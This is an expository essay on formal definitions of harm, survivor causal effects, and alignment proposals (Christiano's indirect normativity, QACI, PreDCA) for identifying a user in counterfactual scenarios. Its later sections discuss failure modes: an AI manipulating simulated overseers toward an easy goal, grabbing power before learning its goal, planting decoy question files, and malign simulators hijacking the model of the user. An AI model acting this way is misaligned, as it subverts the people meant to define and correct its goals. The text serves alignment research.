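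An AI can take harm into account by maximising value − λ × harm, where λ is how strongly it avoids harm. In one example, Alice invests $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An AI that maximises her expected return multiplies the investment by 20, but there is about a one in six chance that she loses money, and the loss is multiplied too. An AI that penalises variance heavily enough cancels, although Alice would usually have done better if it had left her investment alone. If harm is measured against leaving the investment alone and λ is above about 12, the AI makes the $10 trade, which can't leave her worse off than that default however the market moves.

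Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to measuring harm against a default action. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, terrible reaction to the drug. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor's harm to the patient is zero. Beckers and colleagues instead use a default *level* of wellbeing. An action harms someone if it leaves her below that level and if taking it, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. People can disagree about the level. For example, an American waiter who gets no tip has arguably been harmed, while a waiter in a country where nobody expects tips has not.

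They also use a more refined test of causation, which allows some actual facts to stay fixed when the action changes. Suppose a self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead and steers into the safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob. If it had carried on, it would have hit the other car and injured him much more. But if we hold fixed the fact that it never hit the other car, Bob would have been unhurt without the swerve. By their definition, the swerve therefore harmed him, though it did not "strictly" harm him, because he would have been hurt more without it. Bob may reply that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. If he is right, and the model includes that option, the swerve strictly harmed him.

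Beckers and colleagues judge harm within a fixed context, meaning one set of values for all the background factors, including the traffic. Bob counts as the same person in both histories because the modeller labelled one variable as his outcome and kept that label when the car's action changed. This causes no problem here, because he is already in the car when the histories diverge.

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) adapts the idea to AI systems that give a human expert a set of likely answers. Richens and colleagues would start with an expert who used the system and ask how she would have done alone. In the adapted version, the expert got the answer right alone, and the question is whether she would have got it wrong with the system. Designers can then choose settings that keep the average harm below a limit.

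### Patients with no outcome to compare

A treatment can also determine whether there is a patient left to ask about. Suppose a trial measures quality of life after a year, on a scale from 0 to 10, and that these are the facts about ten patients:

| Patients | If treated | If untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Six | 8 | 7 |
| Two | 2 | Dead |
| Two | Dead | Dead |

If all ten patients receive the treatment, eight survive, with an average quality of life of (6 × 8 + 2 × 2) / 8 = 6.5. If none do, six survive, with an average of 7. The treatment improves quality of life by a full point for each of the six patients who survive either way, and it keeps two others alive. The average is still half a point lower with treatment, which is misleading because the two averages cover different people. The first includes the two additional survivors, who are very ill.

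Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, avoids this error by sorting patients by whether they would survive with treatment and whether they would survive without it. This gives four "principal strata": those who live either way, those who live only if treated, those who live only if untreated, and those who die either way. Treatment can change whether a patient survives, but not which stratum she belongs to. Rubin then measures the effect on quality of life only among those who live either way, because only they have a score both with and without treatment. This "survivor average causal effect" is 8 − 7 = 1. He reports the effect on survival separately, and it is also favourable, since eight patients survive with treatment and six without.

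The alternative is to give the dead a score, which raises the same difficulty as giving a default value to scenarios without Alice. With a score of *d* for death, treatment changes the average of all ten patients by 1 − 0.2*d*, so it looks useful if *d* is 0 and pointless if *d* is 5. Rubin declines to choose a score, partly because a frail 90-year-old may prefer a poor quality of life to death while an Olympic athlete may not.

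Nobody can see which group a patient is in. A treated patient who survives might have survived anyway or might have been saved by the treatment. *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2016) notes that the survivor effect can't be determined without further assumptions, though it can be bounded. In a large trial of patients like these ten, if the treatment kills nobody, three quarters of the treated survivors would have lived anyway, but we don't know which. If they are the healthiest three quarters, they average 8. If they include all those who scored 2, they average 6. The effect on them could be anything from −1 to +1, so the trial alone doesn't show whether the treatment improves their lives. Researchers narrow the range using what they know about the patients, such as their age or how ill they were at the start.

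*Truncation by death in the sufficient cause framework* (2026) still defines the effect for those who survive either way, and other researchers have begun to use this group to learn which treatments to recommend. An AI should not maximise the survivor effect alone, because a drug that raised the six patients from 7 to 10 and killed everyone else would have an effect of 3 and look better than the one that saves two lives. *Causal Inference for All* (2026) instead proposes measures that aren't limited to those who survive either way, based on what patients experience up to the point where death makes comparison impossible.

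*Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) points out that the group of patients who would survive with or without the treatment can change during a study. Someone who would be alive after one year either way may not be alive after two. If the effect seems to grow from the first year to the second, the treatment may be helping the same people more, or the people it helped least may no longer be in the group.

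## How have alignment proposals identified the user in counterfactual scenarios?

An AI that reasons about every history the laws of physics allow has no list of the people in them, so its goal has to specify how to identify the user. Alignment researchers have worked out three proposals in some detail. Paul Christiano started from recordings of a person's brain, Tamsin Leake from a file on a person's computer, and Vanessa Kosoy from the fact that a user could have prevented the AI from existing. Nobody could compute any of these definitions exactly, but the hope is that an AI could make good guesses about what they imply.

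### A model of one person's brain

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, set out to define a goal precisely without first working out what is good. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find out what it should value, instead of a list of values. Christiano's definition has three parts:

1. **A person.** H is a mathematical model of one particular human brain, chosen as the simplest model that fits recordings of the person.
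2. **A computer.** T is an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory, such as a Turing machine.
3. **A number.** H uses T for as long as it likes and then outputs a number, U. The AI's goal is to make U as large as possible.

An AI can affect the result of a fixed calculation because the person in the calculation can use T to simulate whole universes, look for the one that contains the AI, and choose the number according to what the AI does there. The AI never has to run the calculation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define and very hard to work out.

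H is a mathematical object, so its definition refers to the same thing in every scenario. If H is a model of Alice, the AI can consider how H would evaluate w3, where Alice never exists, without identifying anyone in w3. Kaplan thought people can't have standard names of the kind that numerals provide for numbers. Christiano in effect gives a standard name to a model of how Alice thinks, which is enough if all we want is her verdict.

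However, this settles only whose judgment the AI follows. H still has to decide whose life matters, and H and Alice may mean different things by "me". One objection in the online discussion *Formalizing value extrapolation* was that if human values are largely selfish, the simulated people might make the AI look after them instead of the biological people outside the simulation. Christiano thought his views about the moral importance of people in hypotheticals would change if he found he was in one.

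H might also reach a bad verdict. One commenter imagined spending a century in a box with a single moral question and giving the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would probably begin by creating a pleasant workplace and a community to work with. Others worried that the person would become absorbed in these pleasures, or that their values would drift before they learned to prevent it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that somebody has to choose whose brain to model, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long. Even leaving hunger out of the model is a moral choice, because hunger makes people less charitable but may also help them sympathise with those who suffer.

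### Wei Dai's objection

Christiano argued that the AI could act sensibly without knowing U exactly. We can tell that U would probably be low if the AI tortured people, so an AI that reasons as well as we do could tell this too.

Wei Dai replied with a variation on the proposal. A cryptographic hash is a short string that is easy to compute from some data but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose we give the AI only a hash of the brain recordings, and redefine H to begin with a search through all possible recordings for the one with that hash. If the hash is long enough, the new definition picks out the same H. We still know that U disfavours torture, because we know whose brain it was, but the AI can't work this out from the formula unless it can break the hash. So we can't assume that the AI will be able to follow all the reasoning about U that we can.

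The example separates reference from knowledge. The AI's goal refers to H in every scenario under either definition, but under the hash definition the AI has no idea what H is like. Similarly, an assistant's goal user(@) refers to Alice before launch, even though the assistant knows nothing about her.

Christiano answered that the AI could notice that humans predict one another well, and either use their models of each other or ask them. Wei Dai doubted that an AI with modest computing power could build a usable model of a human from brain recordings, and didn't see how it could ask about torture when the word had no formal definition. Language models now learn a great deal about people from text, so it is harder than it was in 2012 to imagine an AI that knows nothing about human attitudes to torture. But an AI would still have to discover that the formula was about a human before it could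 use this knowledge.

Another objection was that the AI might influence the simulated people through their predictions of it, so that they chose a goal that was easy to satisfy. One reply was that the simulated people should treat the AI as dangerous and avoid simulating it until they knew how to do so safely. A further worry was that until the AI learned what U favoured, it would have nothing to guide it except a reason to acquire computing power. It might do a lot of damage before it learned that U counted damage as bad.

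### Why Christiano changed the definition

Christiano called this goal inadequate as a solution and never recommended building an AI with it, but he thought it was the first precisely specified goal that was not obviously terrible. He later described the simplest-model definition of a person as "mostly superseded" in a reply in *What is paul-boxing?*. He thought a rough description of a person should only support an instruction such as "do whatever people want", with the advice to ask them when the time comes. Small errors in the description would then matter less.

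He later proposed a different definition as part of research on getting AI systems to report what they know. He gave Wei Dai two reasons for the change. One was Wei Dai's own objection that an AI capable of gaining power might be unable to reason about the abstract formula. The other, which he considered less serious, was that the old definition relied on hypothetical people who are very unlike real ones and might reach bad conclusions.

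The newer definition uses predictions that should be easier for a capable AI to make. The AI predicts what people would say they wanted if they were living under its protection in futures it might bring about. Alice today can delegate a decision to a slightly later Alice, who can delegate it to a still later one. Ideally, each Alice's life would be just like the one Alice will actually lead, so she couldn't tell that she was part of a definition. Because each Alice continues from the one before, it is much easier to say who they are.

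Wei Dai pointed out that a long chain might end in a very improbable future. An AI can gain power without predicting such futures well, so its predictions about the Alice in that future might be poor. Christiano himself raised a different problem. Suppose a later Alice becomes wiser and realises that something went wrong in her past. If she reports it, the AI will aim for a different future and she will never exist, so she has a motive to say that all is well. Christiano thought it was unclear how to deal with this, so the newer definition also remains unfinished.

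### Who else could fit the recordings?

Before he published his definition of H, Christiano (2011) warned in *Hazards for formal specifications* of a danger in identifying a person by the simplest model of their behaviour. Simplicity is usually measured by the length of the shortest program that produces the data, and the shortest program that reproduces someone's behaviour may not be a model of that person. If the universe has a short description, the program might describe the whole universe and then specify where in it to find that behaviour.

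The same issue arises with the Solomonoff prior, an idealised prediction method that uses every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu considers using it to predict what someone will type next. One program simulates the person and their surroundings, another the whole Earth, and another the universe. A simulated universe may contain intelligent beings with aims of their own. If these beings knew that somebody was using the program to make important decisions, they could run a faithful copy of the person for years and then change what the copy types.

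This could affect H if, for example, the shortest direct model of Alice takes 1,000 bits and a program that simulates a universe containing such beings takes 990. Each additional bit halves a program's weight, so the universe program gets 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the direct model. Both programs reproduce every recording of Alice, so no one could detect the mistake from the recordings. The AI would then follow the beings' version of Alice, who might want the AI to serve the beings.

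People disagree about whether this would happen. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* gives a reason for doubt: if the prior is a good way to form beliefs and makes it highly probable that we are in a simulation, then perhaps we should believe we are in one, and nobody has been tricked. The essay also reports a partial change of mind in Christiano's favour. But this reply defends the prior as a guide to belief, and a developer who wanted Alice's verdict would not be satisfied with an altered one, however probable the simulation was.

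*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* questions how beings inside a program could search for universes in which people rely on the Solomonoff prior. No program can compute that prior exactly, so these beings can't use it or simulate anyone who does. This is a reasonable objection to the idealised argument, but it seems weaker when applied to a real AI, which would have to use an approximation that others could compute too.

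### A file as a pointer

Leake's proposal begins with a large file of random data rather than a model of the person. A computer generates the file, perhaps a gigabyte in size, and shows it to Alice. Leake calls this file the question. Alice thinks for a day, then saves another file, the answer. The AI starts only after that. Its goal depends on what Alice would have answered if the question had been something else, such as "What should the utility function be?" followed by enough spaces to make up a gigabyte.

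Leake calls this a question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI. The random file works like a set of coordinates. The same gigabyte of random data is very unlikely to turn up anywhere else, so an AI that finds the file has also found Alice's desk on that day. The file doesn't describe Alice or train the AI to imitate her.

Alice's one day isn't long enough to decide what a powerful AI should do, so she can answer with a formula that refers to the answer she would have given to another question. That question can contain her notes so far. The next hypothetical Alice reads the notes, works for a day and passes on her own notes. The AI has to predict the final answer in this series, and it can't influence the original Alice because her day ended before the AI started running.

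Leake and Persson, working at the alignment organisation Orthogonal, turned the idea into mathematics. To find an n-bit file *b* in a complete state of the world ω, they consider every pair of programs f and g that work together. The program f splits the state into the file and τ, which stands for everything else. The program g combines a file with τ to make a complete state. The pair must satisfy two conditions:

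f(ω) = (b, τ)

f(g(b″, τ)) = (b″, τ), for every n-bit file b″

The first condition means that f finds the file in the actual state. The second means that we can replace it with any other file of the same length, and f will find the new file with the same τ. A shorter text needs padding because the programs replace bits without adding or removing any.

This procedure resembles Pearl's three steps for counterfactuals. The AI infers τ from the actual world, changes the file, and works out what happens next. Alice is part of τ, so she stays the same when the file changes, and nobody has to define her. Unlike Pearl's modeller, who chooses the variables in advance, the AI has to consider every way of dividing the world into a file and everything else.

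### Weighing the candidates

Many pairs of programs satisfy both conditions, and most of them are useless. Leake and Persson give each pair a weight, which in simplified form is

simplicity(f, g) × P(ω) × the average over all n-bit files b′ of [shared past(ω, g(b′, τ)) / running time]

Pairs with shorter descriptions count as simpler. Without this factor, f could "find" the file almost anywhere by combining any n bits, such as part of a photograph, with a key that turned them into the right file. But the key would have to be as long as the file, so for a gigabyte of random data it would add about eight billion bits to the description of f. There is no penalty for the length of τ, since the rest of the world is bound to be complicated.

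P(ω) is the weight of the state ω in a distribution over times, either before or after some known point. Only the highest-weight states count for each pair of programs. Leake and Persson intend this to select the states closest in time, so that someone can't control the search's result by copying the file later.

The running time is the number of steps g takes to insert the new file, plus the number f takes to read it back. The shared past measures how easily the actual state and the altered state could have developed from the same earlier states:

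shared past(ω, ω′) = Σ P(v) × P(ω | v) × P(ω′ | v), summed over earlier states v

A world with a four-bit state shows how the weights work. The first two bits are the file, the third is 1 if the window is open, and the fourth is 1 if Alice is at her desk. The actual state is 1001, so the file is 10, the window is closed and Alice is at her desk.

With pair A, f takes the first two bits as the file and the last two as τ, so τ is 01. Pair B takes the file from the same two bits, but its τ records whether the third bit differs from the first and whether the fourth differs from the second. Both differ, so τ is 11. The table shows the states each pair produces when we insert a file.

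| File inserted | State from pair A | State from pair B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (the original) | 1001 | 1001 |
| 11 | 1101 | 1100 |
| 00 | 0001 | 0011 |
| 01 | 0101 | 0110 |

Pair B meets both formal conditions, but using it to insert 11 makes Alice disappear, because the fourth bit has to differ from the second. An AI that used pair B would therefore be considering a scenario in which no one is in the room to answer.

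Suppose that the simplicity of pair A is 1/4 and that of B is 1/16, that A takes 4 steps and B takes 8, and that P(ω) is the same for both. Let the shared past be 0.8 if the last two bits are as they actually are, and 0.2 if they aren't. Pair A leaves them alone, so its average is 0.8. Pair B changes them for three of the four files, so its average is (0.8 + 3 × 0.2) / 4 = 0.35. Leaving out P(ω), the weights are

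Pair A: 1/4 × 0.8 / 4 = 0.05

Pair B: 1/16 × 0.35 / 8 ≈ 0.0027

So pair A has about 95% of the total. Leake and Persson don't discard the rest, so pair B would still slightly influence the result.

### Finding the answer

After the AI inserts a new question, it has to find the answer in the events that follow. Alice's computer therefore adds a signature calculated from both the question and the answer. The AI searches the future of the altered state for files with a valid signature, using the same method it used to find the question.

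In the tiny world, an answer is a single bit, and a signed answer is a signature bit followed by the answer. The signature is 1 if the question and answer together contain an even number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. If the question is 11, a signed answer of 1 is 01, and a signed answer of 0 is 10. Suppose we insert 11 with pair A, which gives 1101, and Alice then saves 01 over the question. The world is now in state 0101, and the AI finds that she answered 1. The AI can't mistake the unanswered question for an answer, because 11 isn't a valid signed answer to 11. It also can't mistake a reply to the original question for an answer to 11, because the original question was 10, and its signed answers are 11 and 00.

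A one-bit signature would be too short in practice, since half of all files would pass. Leake and Persson want a long signature that also takes a lot of computation to produce. Otherwise, f might generate a signed answer from random noise instead of extracting one that Alice wrote. They don't yet have a formal way to guarantee that f, g, and the AI don't compute signatures themselves.

The AI then interprets the answer as a mathematical function that scores each action it could take. To help it determine which universe it is in and when, Leake and Persson also have it locate two large records of observations, one made before the question and one made afterwards but before the AI starts. To combine the scores from different universes and locations, they consider averaging and a bargaining method that might make threats between different scoring functions less effective.

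### Decoys and accidents

Leake distinguished two ways to find the wrong file. In an innocent mistake, the programs don't divide the world sensibly, and changing the file produces nonsense, as with pair B. In an attack, somebody creates fake question-answer intervals that are easy to find. The attacker might be a distant civilisation or the AI itself. The AI could make its task easier by filling the part of the universe it can reach with fakes. The preference for the states closest in time is a defence against this. One critic pointed out that, in a large enough universe, somebody might fake the whole situation for every possible file. Leake was not confident that using unique data would stop such attackers, and suggested that cryptography might help.

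Accidents could also disrupt the series of hypothetical days. Critics imagined that one of the many Alices might be hit by a truck, or drop a coffee cup on the keyboard and send the AI gibberish. Leake suggested asking a thousand slightly different versions of each question and comparing the answers. This should handle accidents like the dropped cup, but it would help less if somebody built a hostile AI during one of the days and it took control of the answers. Leake conceded that such an AI might get past even a thousand cooperating Alices.

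If the AI simulates these Alices in enough detail to make them conscious, each may cease to exist at the end of her day. Leake thought that the AI could save them or recreate them later, and that an aligned AI would consider their interests when deciding how much detail to simulate.

Leake and Persson believed they had filled in most of the critical details, but they had not settled the signature or how to combine scores. QACI also requires an AI that will pursue whatever goal a formula defines. One critic thought this was the hard part, and that anyone who could build such an AI might find easier ways to use it than QACI. AI companies train today's leading models on text, examples and feedback, and nobody can simply install a formula as a model's goal.

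### The agent who could have stopped the AI

An earlier proposal by Kosoy, Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA), partly inspired QACI. Leake wanted an alternative because it was hard to predict whether Kosoy's mathematics would capture the part of a user's mind that we want an AI to serve.

PreDCA identifies the user without needing a file. Its hypotheses describe both the outputs of programs and the whole physical world from the outside, with the AI as one part of that world. PreDCA counts a program as running in a world if the world would have been different had the program's output been different. For example, if a computer is checking whether a number is prime, a different output would have changed what appears on its screen.

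The AI also needs to know which of these programs are agents and what they want. Kosoy measures how well a program G pursues a utility function U by

g(G | U) = −log Pr[U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G*)]

Here G* is the policy that G actually follows, π is a random policy, and ⌈G⌉ is the boundary across which G receives inputs and acts. (This g is unrelated to the program g in QACI.) The probability is the chance that a random policy does at least as well as the actual one. If only one random policy in 1,024 would get Alice at least as much coffee as she actually gets, her g for coffee is 10, using base-2 logarithms. If half of them would, it is 1. A stone has a g of 0, because every random policy would do at least as well as it does.

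The boundary stays fixed while the policy changes, so the measure compares Alice with others who might have acted from her position. Like Oesterheld's formula for the preferences of physical structures, it gives little weight to results that almost anything would have achieved.

Some utility functions fit an agent's behaviour only because they are so detailed. Kosoy therefore subtracts K(U), the length in bits of the shortest description of U. The probability that the agent has U is proportional to

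2^(g(G | U) − K(U))

Suppose the goal of getting coffee has a g of 10 and takes 6 bits to describe. Its relative likelihood is then 2¹⁰⁻⁶ = 16. Another candidate is the goal of doing exactly what Alice does. If we have seen her make 20 yes-or-no choices, only one policy in 2²⁰ would match them all, so g is 20. But if describing her brain takes 30 bits, this goal's relative likelihood is 2²⁰⁻³⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰, which makes the coffee goal 16,384 times as likely.

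A reader of the proposal pointed out that this advantage may not last. After 100 choices, the g of the second goal would be 100, while the description of Alice's brain would still take only 30 bits. The AI might then conclude that Alice wants only to do exactly what she does. Whether this happens depends on how the random policies are chosen and on how well simpler goals account for her later choices.

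An agent H is a *precursor* of the AI if H could have followed some policy that would have prevented the AI's code from ever running. For example, Alice is a precursor if she could have declined to switch the AI on. The AI follows the utility function that Alice had at a moment before it started running. Her later wishes don't alter this goal, so the AI has nothing to gain by changing her mind. The drawback is that if Alice really does change her mind, the AI takes this into account only as far as the earlier Alice would have wanted.

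The test depends on what would have happened without the AI, but it avoids Ninan's problem of imagining someone without the link that identifies them. The AI first finds Alice in a world where it exists, and only then considers what would have happened if she had acted differently.

Many people are precursors, including anyone who could have cut off the power to the laboratory. Kosoy suggests identifying the user as the closest precursor. To measure closeness, we suppose one agent acts at random and measure how much we could infer from its actions about what the other observes. Alice can see everything the AI displays, so its actions affect her observations quickly and in detail. An engineer at a distant power station learns about those actions later, if at all. The user must still be a precursor, because otherwise the AI could create a new agent, place it in front of the screen and treat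 it as the user.

The definition's test gives no sensible result if a hypothesis implies that Alice was certain to create the AI, because supposing that she didn't contradicts the hypothesis. Kosoy therefore also considers less specific versions of the hypothesis, as long as they aren't much more complicated to describe. Some of these will leave open what Alice does.

### When somebody else made the world

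False hypotheses are a particular danger for PreDCA because it can identify a different user under each hypothesis. Suppose the AI thinks it might be running in a simulation created by someone other than Alice. Under that hypothesis, the creator could have prevented the AI from existing by not running the simulation. The creator is therefore a precursor, and the AI may serve the creator instead of Alice.

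Even a fairly improbable hypothesis about who the user is could lead the AI to serve the wrong person. Suppose the AI gives a probability of 0.9 to the ordinary world, where Alice is the user, and 0.1 to a simulation, where the user is the simulation's creator. One action has a utility of 1 for Alice and 0 for the creator, and another has a utility of 0 for Alice and 20 for the creator. If the AI averages the utilities, weighted by probability, the first action scores 0.9 and the second scores 2, so it serves the creator. If it first rescales each utility function to run from 0 to 1, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and it serves Alice. Kosoy proposes either a rescaling of this kind or a vote in which each hypothesis is weighted by its probability. Neither would help if the simulation became the more probable hypothesis.

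Kosoy's first defence was to classify the precursors in each hypothesis. The AI would discard any hypothesis with a precursor that was clearly not a human, an animal or an AI system that people had already built. To classify a precursor, the AI could use the precursor's intelligence, its computing resources and a rough model of the human brain. Kosoy acknowledged that she had no concrete plan for building a good enough classifier. The rule would also discard a true hypothesis if we lived in a simulation created by aliens.

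She later suggested that the filter might be unnecessary. Her idea relies on a conjecture that two agents will come to agree if they share a world, start with compatible beliefs and can each see what the other sees. If a simulation is detailed enough to fool the AI indefinitely, it must contain a detailed simulation of Alice, so Alice ought to find the hypothesis as plausible as the AI does. The remaining hypotheses would all include Alice in the right causal position, and the AI would serve her in each of them.

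This answer is attractive because it doesn't require defining what a malicious simulator looks like. But the conjecture needs a proof, and Kosoy mentions two difficulties. A simulation might contain only a crude version of Alice that was still good enough to fool the AI. The conjecture might also require the two agents to have similar utility functions, in which case the argument would assume that the AI already shared Alice's goals. A reader asked whether errors in how the AI updates its hypotheses could lead it to accept a subtly wrong model of Alice. Kosoy replied that she intended to use algorithms that provably, or at least conjecturally, find the correct hypothesis with high probability.

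Kosoy has since called this line of work Physicalist Superimitation. It is still a mathematical research programme that AI developers can't yet implement. She has pointed out that once such an AI became confident about who its user was and what they wanted, it would defer to them only as far as their inferred utility function required. A mistake about the user would then be hard to correct.

### When the file, the person or the causal link is missing

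The three proposals rely on different facts about the actual world, so they fail in different circumstances.

| What is missing | Christiano's 2012 definition | QACI | PreDCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recording or file | There is no H. A poor recording may fit somebody else. | A hypothesis without the file gets no weight. | Nothing changes, since PreDCA doesn't use one. |
| The person | H still gives a verdict. | The question may have no genuine answer. | The hypothesis has no user to serve, or the wrong one. |
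| The causal link | U stays the same whatever the AI does. | The AI can't find the answer in the question's future. | Alice doesn't count as the user. |

Christiano's definition works best for scenarios that don't contain Alice, because the AI doesn't need to look for her in them. Its weak point is the connection between the calculation and the actual world. If the person in the calculation never finds our universe, U might be 0.6 whatever the AI does, and the AI would have no reason to prefer one action to another.

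QACI leaves out any hypothesis in which the file doesn't occur. This seems safer than leaving w3 out of Alice's expected wellbeing, since the file was made before the AI started and the AI can't change whether it exists. A missing answer is more dangerous, because Leake and Persson rescale the weights of the scoring functions for each question location to add up to 1, so that a question doesn't count for less when its answer is hard to find. Suppose Alice would have died before answering, and the only signed file in the future is a fake with a weight of one in a million. Rescaling raises the fake's weight to 1. If there were no signed file at all, the rescaled weights would all be zero, which is much better.

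The file also doesn't specify that the person at the desk is Alice. If Bob had been sitting there that day, the AI would follow Bob's answers, even if everyone had expected Alice. That may be acceptable for a procedure that needs a thoughtful person, when it doesn't much matter who. For a goal about Alice, someone would have to make sure that she was the one who read the file, and her answer would have to say what to do about scenarios without her.

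PreDCA doesn't need a recording, and it still works if Alice dies after the AI starts, because it uses the goals she had before. But it may exclude her in a much more ordinary case, where she signs up for an assistant that already has millions of customers. The assistant's code would have run whether or not she joined. She could not have prevented it from existing, so she isn't a precursor. The developers are precursors, and an AI that followed the definition would serve them.
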